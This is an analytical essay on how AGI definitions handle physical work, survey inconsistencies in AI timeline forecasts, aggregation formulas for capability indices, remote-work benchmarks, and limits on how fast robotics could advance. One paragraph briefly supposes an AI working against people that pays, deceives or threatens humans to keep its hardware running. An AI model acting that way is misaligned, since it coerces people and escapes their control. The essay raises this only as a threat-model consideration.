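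Meta released the most developed system of this type, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, which taught it the effects of an arm's movements. To have the system move a cup, researchers give it a picture of the desired result. It predicts a summary of the outcome of each of many possible movements, makes the movement whose summary is closest to the picture's, then looks again and repeats. In laboratories where it had not trained, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65 to 80% of the time.

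LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, takes a different approach and does generate the pixels. A user types a description and can then move around in the scene for a few minutes. The company hopes to train robots and other agents in these scenes. In January 2026 Google opened a prototype to some of its paying subscribers.

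None of these systems reasons as well as a good language model, so they don't support the view that reasoning has to start with a model of the physical world. They are better evidence for the version of the claim about efficiency, since 62 hours is very little practice for a robot. V-JEPA 2 also trained on more than 16,000 hours of video for each hour of robot practice. If training mostly on video continues to work, a machine could learn most of what it needs to know about objects without a body, though it would still have to learn how tightly to hold them from something other than video.

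## How the choice of tasks changes the measure of progress

According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, called Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", in November 2026. The model had done original research that impressed him, but it could not have done a physical task such as changing a tyre. Whether "almost" is fair depends on which tasks count and how much weight each one gets.

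### Definitions with and without physical work

Early definitions of AGI included physical work. One from 1997, quoted by METR, requires systems that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". In 2023 Google DeepMind set out five levels of AGI, from matching unskilled people to outperforming everyone, but counted only non-physical tasks.

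OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work." Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, a figure Erdil used in his 2025 forecast. If wages measure economic value, a system that could do all of those jobs and nothing else would narrowly miss OpenAI's target.

Researchers who survey experts have differed on which tasks human-level AI must be able to do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey about machines that do more than 90% of the tasks in the O\*NET database better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could meet that threshold while failing at some manual tasks, but not at most of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about every task and, separately, about every occupation.

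The most recent of these definitions, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), leaves out physical work. The report presents answers from a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. To meet the definition, an AI system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as the person.

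| Target | What AI must do | Physical work | Date or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) | Replace a company's whole AI research staff | No | 2027, unless developers slow down |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Yes, by implication | 50% by 2047 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026) | Outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050, if it happens this century |
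| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | Yes, by implication | 50% by 2116 |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability | No | GPT-5 scored 57% |

The year 2050 in the table needs some care. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and named 2050 as the middle date if that happens. Taken together, the two answers imply a chance of only about

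0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

by 2050. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%. The experts put it at 75% by 2065, so the matching date is around 2057. (This is rough, because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly what a typical panellist believes.)

On either reading, experts in 2026 gave a later date for non-physical work than researchers in 2023 had given for every task. Leaving out physical work should by itself have made the date earlier, especially after two and a half years of rapid progress. But the two groups were different, the panel had to imagine AI beating very good professionals, and a majority of the panel might take years to agree that AGI existed. Comparing dates from different surveys therefore can't show how many years physical work adds. A survey would have to ask the same people the same question with and without physical work.

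Besides manual skill, the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed leaves out acting on one's own initiative, a gap noted in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions. The definition also doesn't specify whether answering well when prompted is enough. A system might match an educated adult on every test and still be useless as an employee because it never starts a task unprompted.

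### Two survey questions with almost the same target

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked one group when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another when machines could do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself a requirement.

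The forecast date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The two dates should be the same or close, because an occupation consists of tasks, and it is hard to see which occupation could be left once machines can do them all. Other surveys also found a large gap. In 2022 the dates were 2164 for full automation and 2060 for every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey full automation was 122 years away, against about 45 for every task.

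Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they list several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that no major disruption would hold up science. Some people may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone. Or they may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

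Other answers in the survey count against that last explanation, under which the 69 years would measure how much longer researchers expect robots to take. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Those who mainly doubted robots' manual skill would have named jobs such as plumbing and roofing. Instead, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare, which is partly physical, came third, and management and the arts completed the top five.

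The forecasts for single tasks show the same pattern. In 2023, AI researchers expected machines to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 22, and solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. They therefore expected machines to do an electrician's work before a mathematician's, which is the opposite of what Moravec's paradox suggests and of what has happened since.

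The 27-year forecast is also odd because it puts solving open problems in 2050, while the same survey's forecast for machines doing every task, which includes solving open problems, is 2047. Different people answered the two questions, and the three-year difference may be chance. Still, it suggests that respondents don't choose a date for "every task" by going through the tasks and taking the latest date.

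Much of the gap more likely comes from what people had just been thinking about. Before answering about occupations, they had to estimate when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would take even longer to automate, so they probably had several obstacles in mind. People asked about "every task" may instead have guessed about a machine in general. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by putting the list of jobs before the question about tasks.

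The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the participants estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimated the chance after given numbers of years. For machines that can do every task, the first group put an even chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

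*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports raw answers that show an even larger effect for occupations. The median answer was 70 years when participants were asked for the date of an even chance, but 10% when they were asked for the chance within 50 years. Together, these answers imply a strange forecast in which the chance reaches only 10% after 50 years and then rises to 50% over the next 20.

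The way the answers are combined can also change the date. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. If 30 out of 100 researchers think that full automation will practically never happen, the average can't rise much above 70%, however sure the other 70 are. Adamczewski calculates that, with this method, the full automation of labour doesn't become 80% likely until 2843.

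Adamczewski prefers the median, and treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question, giving them equal weight. This method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also shows more of the disagreement by reporting that the middle half of the experts' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

Combining the two questions is sensible if they mean the same thing, but if some people had different events in mind, 2073 is a forecast of neither. Even so, it is better than the usual practice of reporting only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the earlier one, for tasks, and one gave both. A reader of these articles would think that AI researchers expect machines to do everything by 2047, when the same survey also supports a date in the next century.

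### One machine and three scores

Even people who agree on a list of tasks have to decide how to add them up. Imagine an index in which cognitive tasks have a weight of 60% and physical tasks 40%. A machine scores 0.9 on the cognitive tasks and 0.1 on the physical ones. The weighted average is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, is

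0.9^0.6 × 0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.37

and the minimum is 0.1. So the same machine is more than halfway to human level, or about a third of the way, or has hardly begun.

The average is the right summary when tasks are separate and their results add up. If a firm has 60 hours of desk work and 40 hours of manual work, and a machine can take over 90% of the desk work and 10% of the manual work, it saves 58 of the 100 hours. The minimum is the right summary when one machine has to do everything without help. A robot that looks after a frail man living alone can't do the job if it can't lift him off the floor, however well it plans his meals and medicines.

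The geometric mean suits cases between these two, in which each ability makes the other more valuable and can partly make up for a lack of it. Economists often describe the output of labour and machinery this way. By this measure, raising the physical score from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the total from 0.37 to 0.49, while making the cognitive score perfect raises it only to 0.40. By the simple average, perfecting the cognitive score raises the total slightly more, so the choice of formula also affects where further work seems most useful.

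The weights matter as much as the formula. The next table keeps the machine's scores fixed and changes only the weight of cognitive work.

| Weight of cognitive tasks | Reason for the weight | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Physical work does not count | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 60% | The invented index | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 46% | Share of US wages from jobs that people can do at home | 0.47 | 0.27 |
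| 15% | Middle of Karpathy's guess for work done from home | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The lower rows understate progress, because a job that nobody can do from home still includes a lot of cognitive work. A nurse, for example, writes notes and explains treatments. But no weighting is neutral, and leaving out physical tasks gives them a weight of zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a simple average of their ten areas, which gave 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. If they had added physical skill as an eleventh area and GPT-5 had scored zero on it, the total would have dropped only to 52%. An average can hide a complete failure in one area, and GPT-5's total already included a zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and zero on this would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

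Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average for this reason and applies the geometric mean to the same scores, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (by Fourati's figures) to 16%. The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles a score of zero. A single zero makes any geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth. Replacing it with one hundredth, which is just as reasonable for a system that remembers almost nothing, gives about 39%.

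Strict measures also make progress look sudden. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise no better. The average rises by three points, to 61%, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. If such an index included physical skill, a modest advance in robot hands could look like a leap towards human level, after years in which strong results in mathematics had barely raised the score.

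### Remote work as a test

An index of abilities does not show whether a system can do paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested this with 240 freelance projects, most of them real jobs that clients had paid for. The projects included animated videos, product designs, architectural drawings, computer games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours, and the longest had taken several hundred.

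An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the tasks. Many failures were basic. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents often missed faults that anyone looking at the result would have seen, so poor perception was part of the problem.

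By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), an automatically written news brief. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a year, AI went from completing about six of these projects to about a hundred.

The 41.3% figure counts every project equally, whether it cost $50 or $10,000, so it doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. The agent that succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in 2025 would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because those projects were cheaper than average.

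Mazeika and colleagues also left out a good deal of remote work:

- work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as managing a project
- open-ended jobs, in which a contractor stays for months and does whatever comes up
- work whose results take time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results
- work on a client's live systems, and software that evaluators could not open in a web browser
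- most legal work, for reasons of privacy
- most writing, because AI could already do many of the projects

Including writing would have raised the score, but including clients and colleagues would probably have lowered it. Every brief in the index is complete, whereas finding out what the client wants is often the hard part of a job. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people on tasks the index leaves out.

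The index also leaves out all physical labour, even a photographer's visit to a client. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is strong evidence that AI is getting better at seeing, designing and checking its own work on a screen, but it doesn't show whether handling objects is the hardest part of human-level AI.

### Which questions depend on hands

AI doesn't need a body for some tasks, such as AI research. Researchers read papers, write code, start training runs and interpret the results, all through a computer. Lifland and colleagues can therefore forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027 without forecasting anything about robots. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish automated AI research from AGI. They call a system that can run the whole research process by itself "Recursive AI", and note that it might arrive before or after AGI.

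Automated research could still run short of chips and real-world data, as Erdil expects. In 2025 he also argued that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general. He gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next ten years, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for several months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. Factories make the chips, so physical work can hold back AI research even though researchers don't do that work themselves.

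An AI could also do several kinds of serious harm without a body. It could attack power grids or banks through a network. Making a dangerous virus requires laboratory work, but a person could do that on the AI's instructions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event involving deaths by 2050. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by that date. So at least some of them expect serious harm from AI that can't yet match professionals at office work, let alone manual work.

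Physical skill matters more for dangers in which AI no longer needs people. Somebody has to replace failed chips, repair cooling systems and keep power stations running. Until robots can do this, an AI that worked against people would depend on some of them to keep it running, whether it paid, deceived or threatened them. That limits what such an AI could do without endangering itself, but it could still do a great deal of damage.

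Replacing most human labour would require AI to do physical work too. Hendrycks and colleagues use the name "Replacement AI" only for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. If AI took over every American job that people can do from home, the jobs that pay the other 54% of wages would remain. Much of that work is the rough manual work for which Simon made an exception in 1960. It would also limit the benefit of automating the other jobs. For example, a client who got an architect's drawings for nothing would still have to wait for the bricklayers.

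### Whether automated research would soon solve robotics

One could reply that hands are only a temporary obstacle. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, thousands of automated researchers could work on robot control day and night, invent better ways to learn from video, and build more accurate simulations for robots to practise in. People can already do some chores by steering a robot remotely, so automating those chores requires only a better control program, which automated researchers could write. As an early sign of this, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics evaluations and designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

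This argument is strong where software is the obstacle. It is weaker where progress requires something to happen in the physical world at its own speed. Suppose that 30% of the time in a ten-year robotics programme goes into thinking and programming, and 70% into building prototypes, collecting data on touch and running trials. If AI makes the thinking a hundred times faster, the programme takes

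10 × (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 7 years

Even infinitely fast thinking could not bring it below seven. Cleverer researchers would probably need fewer prototypes and trials, so the 70% would shrink as well, but no one knows by how much. Most of the disagreement about how soon robots follow automated research is about the size of that reduction.

Testing for safety is harder to shorten. If a robot causes an injury once in N hours on average, the chance that it runs for T hours without one is e^(−T/N). A run without injuries is convincing only if this chance is small, say 5%, which requires T to be about 3N. To show that a care robot injures someone less than once in a million hours, a company therefore needs about three million hours without an injury. This takes 34 years with ten robots running day and night, or about four months with a thousand. Simulations can find many faults beforehand, but a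 simulation that models friction or skin slightly wrong will miss the faults that matter most.

Having many robots makes testing faster, but building them takes time. Suppose replacing most manual work takes a billion robots, and factories make a million in the first year and double their output every year. After n years they have made (2ⁿ − 1) million, which passes a billion in the tenth year. If they instead make a million in the first six months and double their output every six months, it takes five years. Robots that help to build robots might make the faster rate possible, but supplies of mined materials, motors and power would have to grow as fast.

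The two sides are partly forecasting different events. Grace and colleagues asked about feasibility, so a single robot that could wire a house better and more cheaply than an electrician would count as success. Automated research might produce that robot within a few years, but electricians would keep their jobs until factories had made enough robots.
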